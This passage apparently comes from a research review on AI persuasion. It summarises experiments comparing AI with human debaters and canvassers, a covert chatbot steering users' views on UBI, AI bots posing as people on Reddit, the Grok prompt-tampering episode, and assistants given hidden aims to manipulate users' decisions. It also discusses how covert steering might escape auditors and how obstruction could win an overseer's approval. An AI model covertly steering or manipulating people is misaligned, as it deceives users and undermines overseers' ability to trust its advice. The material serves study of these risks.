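| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

*Points on a 0 to 100 scale. The humans' effects are relative to the control group.*

AI's own effect was about 13 points. The leads in the table are based on its average across all three experiments. The debaters trailed by 6.0 points when compared only with the AI conversations in their own experiment. AI did better on all ten issues, and its lead was larger among people who were initially relatively opposed to a proposal (8.7 points) than among those relatively in favour (3.7).

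For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how persuasive each of their conversations had been, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5), and they still trailed AI by 4.1 points.

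There was little sign that these averages concealed a few people who can beat AI. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure an individual well. Still, persuaders within each group seem to have differed little in true ability, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.7 points, so someone five points better than their peers would be very unusual.

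### Where AI's advantage comes from

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The estimated difference in persuasion between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

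The researchers attribute AI's advantage to information density. The limits reduced fact-checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. They also lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was.

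However, the number of claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, who made only four or five per conversation, yet it only tied with them. The limits also shortened the AI's messages and made people wait, and either change might have affected the result. The experiment does show that AI's lead depends on how much it can write in the time available. AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did in these experiments, which counts against Liu and colleagues' suggestion that models win by sounding more certain.

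If people are persuaded by sheer volume, they might be responding to the impression of a strong case rather than to the arguments themselves. They were also bad at noticing unreliable claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

The tie is only partly reassuring, because a campaign that cannot hire thousands of champion debaters can still run thousands of copies of a model that is as persuasive as they are, even when the model is slowed to their typing speed.

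### Beyond a text chat

Typed conversation suits AI unusually well because people type much more slowly than they speak. The debaters produced 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, while people speak at around 150. A debater could have said nearly 240 words in the time it took to type one message, which is close to the length of AI's average reply. A talking AI would need about two minutes to deliver that reply at a pace the listener could follow. A spoken contest would therefore probably shrink AI's lead, even if tone of voice and rapport made no difference.

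The software also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaigner could use answers prepared in advance. Everyone was talking to a stranger, so the experiments cannot show whether AI would be more persuasive than a friend, a doctor or a trusted colleague.

Face-to-face contact may help human persuaders less than one would expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But none of these studies compared human persuaders with AI.

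Linch gives the laboratory results less weight than the apparent lack of AI persuasion in the world, and puts AI's overall ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. Besides arguing about policy, that judgement covers building relationships, negotiating and capturing the attention of a mass audience, so it is compatible with AI winning this contest. The contest is closest to the threat from a misaligned model that advises its overseers, because such a model would normally communicate in text, with no limit on length.

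Most of the effect on opinions eventually disappeared. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, compared with 14% of AI's effect here after a much longer gap.

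Politeness alone is unlikely to explain the remaining 1.9 points, but it may explain some of the 11 points that disappeared. A threat estimate for a text conversation about policy with a model from late 2025 or early 2026 should assume an effect of 13 points immediately afterwards and 2 points after ten months.

### From opinions to petitions

Many of the threats depend on what people do, which opinion ratings do not measure. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. The researchers counted people as signing only if they then went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed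 to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the second, in March 2026, they raised it by 19.7 points. The second experiment used different strategies and some different petitions, so the larger effect isn't good evidence that newer models are better at persuading people to sign. People in the first experiment also gave the organisation behind the petition an average of 8 pence more from a bonus they had earned.

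Signing rose much more than support for the petitions. In the second experiment, the conversations raised support by 0.15 SD. Because signing is a yes-or-no outcome, its 19.7-point rise is at least 0.39 SD, whatever the starting rate. Many people must therefore have signed without changing their opinion much.

The researchers also compared the conditions within each experiment to see whether those that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that effects on opinion perfectly predicted effects on signing, and 0 would mean no relationship.

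Neither correlation is strong evidence. With 15 conditions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight, from −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, and chance could easily move each estimate by a point or two, which leaves little real variation to predict. The correlations also compare conditions rather than individuals, so they can't show whether a person who warms to a cause becomes more likely to sign.

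The researchers assigned the models' instructions at random, which provides stronger evidence. In the first experiment, telling a model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, giving information was again among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it raised signing the least, by about 16 points compared with an average of 20 for the other strategies.

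Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would sign raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. A model that could mix all the strategies did best, raising signing by 23.7 points. So the most consistent finding about AI and opinions, that facts persuade, may not apply to action. Other results based on opinion ratings, such as the small benefit of personalisation and the gains from larger models, may not apply either.

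An exploratory analysis suggests why the effects on opinion and action differed. Support rose mainly among people who did not already back the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Someone who already agrees with a petition does not need persuading, but may never have got round to signing one. The researchers checked whether the pattern arose because supporters were already near the top of the opinion scale and had little room to move. They concluded that this did not explain the difference, although a new experiment designed to test it would be more convincing.

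Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes people's opinions, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on opinions they already hold. A group that wants money, signatures or protesters can get them through mobilisation alone, if it can find enough sympathisers. Opinion surveys would be little help in detecting such a campaign, because opinions would hardly change. But mobilising people can be much harder in the real world than in a survey. Acronym's eight months of online ads in 2020 raised turnout by only 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards its candidate.

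### Raising money

In their fourth experiment against experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could also beat professionals at getting people to act. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to an AI about a neutral topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had worked well in the petition experiments.

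The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, or 3.2 times as much. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more.

The 14.7 pence difference is a better figure than the ratio. Both effects are measured against the same control group of only 341 people, so an error in that group's average would shift them together. If the control group gave 4 pence more than it typically would, the true effects would be 10.6 and 25.3 pence, a ratio of 2.4. If it gave 4 pence less, they would be 2.6 and 17.3 pence, a ratio of 6.7. The difference between Claude and the canvassers is 14.7 pence in either case, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

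Linch objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may not predict real donations. The canvassers' normal work was very different. AppcoUK's figures imply that its donors gave Save the Children about £36 each of their own money, whereas the participants were dividing up a small windfall. The canvassers also had to type instead of talking to people face to face. Nobody has tested whether Claude could persuade a stranger to give £36, or whether it would beat a canvasser working in person.

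When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much they gave. This matters much more for a charity that hopes for regular donors than for a fraudster, who may need only one payment.

In both the petition and donation experiments, participants earned about £12 an hour and could act within minutes of the conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Velez and colleagues found much smaller effects when a chatbot tried to persuade people during everyday use. The petition results therefore support an estimate of 13 to 20 percentage points for a small action that people can take on the spot once they are in the conversation, but not for votes, large payments or anything that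 requires effort days later.

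## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday use

In almost all experiments on AI persuasion so far, the researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place. A chatbot provider that wanted to steer its users would have to find openings in conversations about recipes, homework and spreadsheets. In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues tested how much this difference matters. They built a chatbot, paid thousands of people to use it as an everyday assistant, and had it covertly argue against some users' views on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.

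### How the experiment worked

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. The chatbot worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user chose Claude Sonnet 5. Participants could import a summary of their preferences from an assistant they already used. For about four weeks, they earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip, which gave them time to get used to the chatbot.

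Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their own view of UBI.
- 1,106 people had an ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also had an ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on whatever they liked.

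The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot to bring up UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted, for example when someone was already talking about jobs or taxes. Another AI model checked for mentions that seemed forced, and if one came in the last paragraph of a reply, the software deleted it before the user saw it.

Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income because covert persuasion had a good chance of working on it. Few Americans have firm views on the policy, and it relates naturally to everyday questions about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it as a response to unemployment caused by AI, but no obvious stake in a subject like abortion.

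### One point against twenty-one

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 SD towards the side the chatbot argued for. The interval ran from almost zero to 0.069 SD. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of UBI, three questions (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
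| Yes or no to $1,500 a month for every adult (pp) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about UBI per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| "Trying to persuade me" (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| "Biased" (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

*From Velez and colleagues. The first three rows are effects in the direction the chatbot argued. The last two are increases in agreement with statements about the chatbot.*

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test but would be right at the threshold on a two-sided test. The weekly surveys, which included only one of the three questions, showed no significant effect in any week and no sign of growth. On the yes-or-no question, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with one large enough to decide a close referendum.

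The models could persuade people. In a separate experiment before the launch, a single open conversation about UBI shifted people's views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Part of the gap arose because the chatbot mentioned UBI in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the covert group had not seen a single mention. The researchers then gave every group a daily economics story and suggested questions about money on the home page, which created more chances to mention UBI. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw a mention. Many of the mentions were also too hedged to count as an argument for the intended side.

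Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard at least one real argument for that side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives the effect on those reached, which Velez and colleagues put at 0.068 SD. Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five, from 0.068 to 0.36, arises because the argument had a much smaller effect on the people who heard it. Both factors are rough. The interval for the effect on those reached runs from 0 to 0.136, so the second factor could be as low as 2.6 or far higher than five. If the hedged mentions also moved anyone, the effect of a real argument was smaller than 0.068.

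One reason the chatbot's argument was so much weaker is that it was shorter. The chatbot typically used 54 words on UBI each time it raised the subject, a quarter of the 212 words in an open conversation. But the people it reached heard the argument in about 2.7 conversations each, or very roughly 150 words in total. If the effect were proportional to the number of words, that should have produced around 70% of the open conversation's effect, or 0.25 SD.

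Fading may explain some of the shortfall, since the open conversation came minutes before the final questions and most of the covert mentions came days or weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to raise UBI in the last 24 hours, against 0.059 for those with an opening in the last week and 0.034 overall. This pattern fits decay, but recent arguments probably didn't cause the whole difference. The chatbot used only about one in nine openings, so most people in the 24-hour group probably heard nothing about UBI that day. People in that group had also been discussing money just before the survey, and they may differ from the rest.

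The project's earlier conversations about social media are a better guide to decay, and they kept about 60% of their effect after three weeks. Nearly half of the people who saw a mention of UBI first saw one in the last three weeks, so decay at that rate would probably explain a factor of two at most.

The remaining explanation is the setting. Someone who has asked about a household budget has little reason to think much about an aside on UBI, and if they don't respond to it, the chatbot has no objections to answer. They also can't agree out of politeness with a persuader they haven't noticed, whereas politeness may account for some of the 0.36 SD. To separate these explanations, researchers could insert a 54-word aside into a conversation about something else and ask people about UBI immediately afterwards.

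Clumsy execution also weakened the covert persuasion. Its effect was about a quarter of the open conversation's among people who had opposed UBI (0.057 against 0.22 SD), but only about a twentieth among those who had supported it (0.022 against 0.42 SD). The models were worse at arguing against UBI in passing, and often described its benefits before expressing any doubt. Almost two thirds of the covert group got the arguments against UBI, so a provider that gave its models better instructions might achieve a noticeably larger effect than the average here. However, this comparison was unplanned and the estimates are imprecise.

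Velez and colleagues also report that more exposure didn't increase the effect. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings there would be. The third of people with the most predicted openings heard 2.4 times as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. This is weak evidence, because even if the effect were exactly proportional to the number of conversations, the gap between those two thirds would be only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment was too small to detect.

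### An old discrepancy

In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why messages changed many people's minds in experiments, while surveys of the public suggested that they affected very few. An experimenter controls who gets the message, whereas people outside the laboratory mostly choose what they read and watch. Following Hovland, Iyengar (2009) therefore warns in *Laboratory Experiments in Political Science* that the control that makes an experiment convincing also makes its results harder to generalise.

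Hovland also blamed the surveys, because they relied on people's memory of what they had seen. In experiments by Iyengar and Stephen Ansolabehere, more than half of the people who watched a political ad couldn't recall it half an hour later. Surveys that sort people by what they remember therefore tend to miss real effects. A randomised field experiment avoids this problem because the researchers know whom they assigned to the message.

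Later studies compared the two settings more directly. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, used two US government announcements, a 2007 warning about Medicare's finances and the 2008 launch of a new citizenship test. At about the same time, they ran survey experiments that gave people similar facts. The facts changed knowledge and opinions in the survey experiments, but the real announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. They did affect people likely to have seen the news coverage, but these effects were smaller than in the surveys and sometimes went in the opposite direction. Many people learned the facts without changing their opinions. This is the same two-part pattern as in the UBI experiment, although Barabas and Jerit could not randomise who followed the news.

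In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) randomly assigned 12,000 registered voters from one Florida county to a laboratory or field experiment. They invited half to a laboratory, where some read four stories from the local newspaper on a screen. From the other half, they picked households at random to get the same newspaper free on Sundays. The effects were significantly larger in the laboratory, especially on opinions closely tied to the stories. The gap narrowed when people in the two settings answered after similar delays, which supports the idea that it arose partly because effects fade over time.

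None of this earlier work tested messages hidden inside other content, and the size of the gap varied with the subject and the measure. The work gives us reason to expect a chatbot to persuade less in daily use than in a survey, but it doesn't justify dividing every survey result by ten.

### When people raise the subject themselves

The social media test points the other way. For nine days in July 2026, whenever one of the 4,423 participants brought up social media, the chatbot followed one of two hidden instructions. Under one, it gave a balanced account of how social media affects mental health. Under the other, it emphasised the benefits, volunteered no harms and steered web searches towards favourable sources. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot during this period, so the test did not rely on them raising the subject unprompted.

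The slanted version had an immediate effect of 0.168 SD, five times the covert effect on UBI and nearly half the effect of the open conversation. The effect shrank further after the three-week follow-up. It was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD over the next five weeks and a statistically insignificant 0.03 SD at the final survey, about nine weeks on.

Beliefs about harm changed most. People became less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and their agreement was still about 0.1 SD lower after eight weeks. Support for banning under-16s from social media hardly changed. As with the Medicare news, people's beliefs about the facts shifted without a clear change in their views on policy.

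The test was not preregistered, but the comparison with a balanced chatbot is sensible. An ordinary assistant would probably give a roughly balanced answer, which a provider trying to persuade users would replace with a slanted one.

Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people overtly to have a meaningful effect. Their own social media result doesn't fit this very well. The chatbot was instructed never to disclose its aim, but it still persuaded people because they were asking about the subject. A lack of opportunities limited covert persuasion in the UBI experiment. A provider may find few opportunities to influence an election, because people seldom discuss elections with chatbots, but it would have enough for health, consumer products or AI itself.

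The secret experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, seems to fit this account. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that a University of Zurich team checked AI-written replies and posted them there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots posed as a trauma counsellor, a survivor of sexual assault and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

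Users of the forum can award a "delta" to a comment that changes or seriously challenges their view. The Decoder reports that the bots earned 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about one for every 13. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that, according to an anonymous draft of the results, the AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters.

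That multiple should carry little weight. The team decided not to publish, according to a university statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), so nobody can check the analysis. Giving a delta is a public gesture and good manners on the forum, and the person who gives one may be back to their old view a week later. Human commenters are a poor control group because they choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. The bots also lied about who they were, so even a sound estimate would combine the effect of their arguments with that of any sympathy their false life stories won.

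The experiment shows that AI accounts could take part in a well-moderated forum for four months and persuade some of its users before the moderators found out. Nobody had asked the users for consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

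### What users noticed

Although the chatbot in the UBI experiment rarely mentioned UBI, people in the covert group agreed more strongly than users of the ordinary chatbot that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it, by 0.113 SD in both cases. The researchers added these questions shortly before the final survey and treat the results as exploratory. All four differences are only just significant after correction for multiple tests.

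The loss of goodwill was about three times as large as the change in opinion. Covert persuasion was also hardly less noticeable than open persuasion, relative to how much it changed opinions. In both the covert group and the open conversation, people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them rose about four times as much as their opinions changed.

A provider might still accept that drawback, since the covert group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the chatbot no less. But they were paid to use it, so the experiment is a poor test of whether real customers would leave.

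Arguing harder would make the attempt to persuade more obvious. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of covert conversations and generated new replies using the open persuader's instructions. A model trained to predict what users like scored the new replies 0.41 SD lower than the originals.

Elon Musk's chatbot Grok gave an extreme and crude example on 14 May 2025, when it spent a few hours inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on X. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) describes one that began with a question about a baseball player's statistics. According to SpaceDaily, Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. Chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are often unreliable, but xAI, which makes Grok, confirmed part of this one. It said that someone had changed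 the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic.

Users noticed the change almost at once because Grok raised the subject where it plainly didn't belong, which the UBI chatbot had instructions to avoid. The episode is evidence about a company's internal controls, not about how far such steering moves beliefs. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The case is a reason to doubt that the insider safeguards that Google's framework relies on would be enough at every company.

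After the May episode, xAI published Grok's prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring. Two months later, it had to remove another directive after Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Published prompts also can't reveal a slant that a company has trained into the model.

Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could catch covert steering by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers. In their data, the covert chatbot argued its assigned side of UBI in 1.21 conversations per person, versus 0.01 for the ordinary one. An auditor who tested the right subject would find a difference that large within a few dozen conversations. Detection would be harder if the auditor didn't know which subject to test, or if the provider steered only selected users. The UBI chatbot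 chose its side according to each person's existing opinion, so an auditor with a blank account might have seen nothing unusual.

### How far the result carries

Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion look stronger than it would be in practice. Opinions on UBI should be easy to move, and Velez and colleagues would expect smaller effects on a polarising issue or in a prominent election. The payments and the economics stories also created more opportunities for persuasion. They estimate that it would have taken 11 more weeks to reach as many people without the changes to the home page.

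A determined company could also do more than this chatbot did. The instruction was deliberately mild, and the models had not been trained to persuade. Such training made some models considerably more persuasive in the 707-issue experiments. Unlike the social media version, the UBI chatbot had no instructions to favour slanted sources. People had used it for only a month beforehand, and they knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive material. The sample was also unusual. Fewer than one in a thousand emailed voters signed up, and participants were more Democratic and more politically active than voters in general.

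The average member of the covert group also read only about 65 words of argument over the eight weeks, based on 1.2 conversations per person and 54 words per conversation. We can learn little from this about a chatbot that slants every answer on a subject its user asks about daily. That exposure would be closer to that of the Fox viewers who watched up to seven hours of CNN a week. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the last one but dropped it because the effect was so small, and nobody knows whether the covert effect lasted.

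The best available estimate of the effect is 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, when a provider has to bring up the subject itself and wants to stay hidden. If users already ask about the subject, 0.17 SD is a better starting estimate, falling to 0.10 SD within three weeks after the provider stops steering. A provider that kept steering might maintain the 0.17 SD effect or increase it, but no experiment has yet run long enough, with enough exposure, to test this.

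## Manipulative design and assistants with hidden aims

Most of the persuaders described so far gave people reasons, honest or not. Deception and pressure might be more effective. They might also do most of their damage to a few people, which would barely change the average effect.

### Making it hard to refuse

Dark patterns are website and app designs that manipulate people without argument, by confusing them or wearing them down until they agree to something they don't want. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told a representative sample of American consumers that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and randomly varied what they had to do to decline it. Compared with people who saw a neutral design, those who saw a mild dark pattern were more than twice as likely to stay in the plan, and those who saw an aggressive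 one were almost four times as likely. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but nobody paid anything.

If 10 in 100 people would keep the plan under a neutral design, these ratios mean that at least 10 more would keep it with the mild pattern and nearly 30 more with the aggressive one. Every group started out enrolled, so the differences come from the obstacles rather than the default.

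Obstacles can work without changing people's opinion of the plan. Some people would like to refuse but don't think it's worth the time, and others press the wrong button or think they have already refused. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) measured both problems in a field experiment on cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask website visitors for permission to track them. Participants installed a browser extension that showed them randomly chosen banners and enforced their choices where it could.

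Participants took 7.3 seconds to deal with a neutral banner, and more than 50% longer when they had to open a settings menu. Farronato and colleagues value people's time at $36 an hour, so the extra click costs about 4 cents. Someone who would pay 2 cents to stop a site from tracking them will therefore reject cookies when the button is visible and accept them when it is hidden, even though their opinion about privacy is the same. About 52% of participants also thought that closing the banner rejected cookies, although most US websites treat it as acceptance.

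Hiding the "reject all" button reduced rejections by 17.8% on websites that the researchers had asked people to visit, but by only 9.4% during a week of ordinary browsing. Purely visual tricks had smaller effects. Putting "accept all" first raised acceptance by at most 3.8%, and greying out the other buttons raised it by less than 2%. These figures don't contradict the fourfold increase, because one extra click is a much weaker obstacle than an aggressive dark pattern, but they are a better guide to the effect of a small obstacle in daily life.

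Aggressive designs also annoyed people, but mild ones did not, so Luguri and Strahilevitz suggest that the mild ones are very profitable. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild designs, so the average understates the effect on them.

Companies have reason to try such designs on a large scale. Smith (2025) reports in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* that Amazon settled allegations by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had deceived tens of millions of people into joining Prime and then made it hard to leave. Amazon said it had always followed the law. The alleged number of people deceived does not measure the size of the designs' effect, because some of them would have joined anyway.

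An AI assistant that manages subscriptions could use the same methods. So could one that makes recommendations to an overseer, if each takes a minute to approve and an hour of paperwork to reject. The overseer might then approve a proposal without being persuaded that it was right. Obstruction is much less useful for changing beliefs.

### Assistants that steer people towards bad choices

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested 233 people recruited through the Chinese app WeChat and the survey site Prolific. Each person faced three hypothetical decisions. About half the participants made decisions about purchases, involving a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The others had to decide how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work.

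Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that showed signs of a scam, or blaming oneself for everything. People rated the options before and after talking to GPT-4o for at least ten turns. GPT-4o had one of three sets of instructions, assigned at random. The first was to help the user, and the second was to secretly steer the user towards a particular harmful option. The third was the same as the second, plus a list of manipulation tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

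| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Purchases: favoured the good option at the end | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotional problems: favoured the good option at the end | 66% | 37% | 40% |

*Share of decisions. The second and fourth rows are sums of categories that Sabour and colleagues report.*

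The headline figures are the ones for switching, but they include people who merely moved from one harmful option to another. The share who ended up favouring the good option is easier to interpret. For purchases, the hidden aim lowered it by about 33 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives different switching rates for purchases, 62.3% and 35.8%, which do not match its detailed results.)

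Part of the gap comes from the neutral assistant's good advice. For emotional problems, people's average rating of the good option rose from 7.2 to 8.3 out of 10 with the neutral assistant. With the assistant that had a hidden aim, that rating barely changed, from 6.9 to 6.7, while the rating of the option it promoted rose from 5.8 to 7.2. Many of this second group lacked help recognising the good option, more than they were talked out of it.

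Only about 40 people used each version in each set of decisions, and the significance tests treat one person's three decisions as if they came from three people. Counting each person only once gives a rough interval of 14 to 53 points for the 33-point gap, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The choices were also hypothetical. Participants read a description of somebody else's needs and budget, the products had no brand names, and they lost nothing by choosing badly. The gap is about as large as the 34 points by which chatbots shifted the choice of sponsored ebooks, where people also seem to have cared little about what they chose. Real customers would have more reason to be careful, though they still fall for scams.

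Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough by itself, because the two manipulative versions had similar results. But the version without the list of tactics also had a points system that rewarded success and instructions to consider the user's vulnerabilities before each reply. The list may also have made the hidden aim easier to notice. When the researchers asked for overall impressions, 29% of people choosing purchases with the tactics version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the other manipulative version, though this difference could be due to chance. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful.

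### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Google's published results on manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro are based on a much larger set of experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investment and health supplements.

Participants gave their view on a 0 to 100 scale, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups talked to Gemini, which had a hidden aim. The researchers told it not to deceive or invent misinformation in one group, and to use particular manipulative tactics in the other. The third group read cards that also argued for one side. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by donating part of a bonus to a campaign group, staking money on their investment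 plan or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only at the end.

| | Cards | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
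| Investment: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

*Calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' counts and odds ratios. The first three rows cover people who began on the opposite side.*

Crossing the midpoint counts as changing sides, so a move from 48 to 52 counts as much as a move from 10 to 90. The effects on spending were smaller than those on opinions, and only the one on investment was statistically significant. Even that effect is hard to call harm, because people staked the money on a plan they had made themselves, and the model sometimes argued for the safer fund.

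Unlike Sabour and colleagues' experiment, which compared bad advice with good advice, Google's compared a one-sided conversation with one-sided cards. It therefore measured how much the conversation added to the effect of the biased cards, which probably understates the model's total effect. It also can't show how much worse off people were than they would have been with an honest assistant.

Frequent use of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict success. Another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden aim. The share of people who changed sides was only about 4 percentage points higher with the instructions, with a rough interval from −2 to 10. The instructions had more effect on health, where 55% of people changed sides with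 them and 41% without, and on investment, where they significantly increased the share whose existing preference became much stronger, from 42% to 49%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tactics, however, because only one of the two versions had instructions to avoid deception. In the health studies, participants found the model less helpful and more repetitive than in the other studies, and Akbulut and colleagues think its safety training may have interfered. The cards were also unusually persuasive in the health studies, perhaps because they looked like customer reviews.

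People were less likely to go along with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations do not show which tactics work, because the model may have used fear when someone was already resisting. The AI judge that counted the tactics also agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of hard cases, and errors of that kind tend to hide real relationships.

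Results differed mostly between India and the other two countries, Britain and the United States. Indian participants were more likely to sign up for something or spend money in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their existing view. An estimate based on British or American volunteers may therefore be wrong for much of the world.

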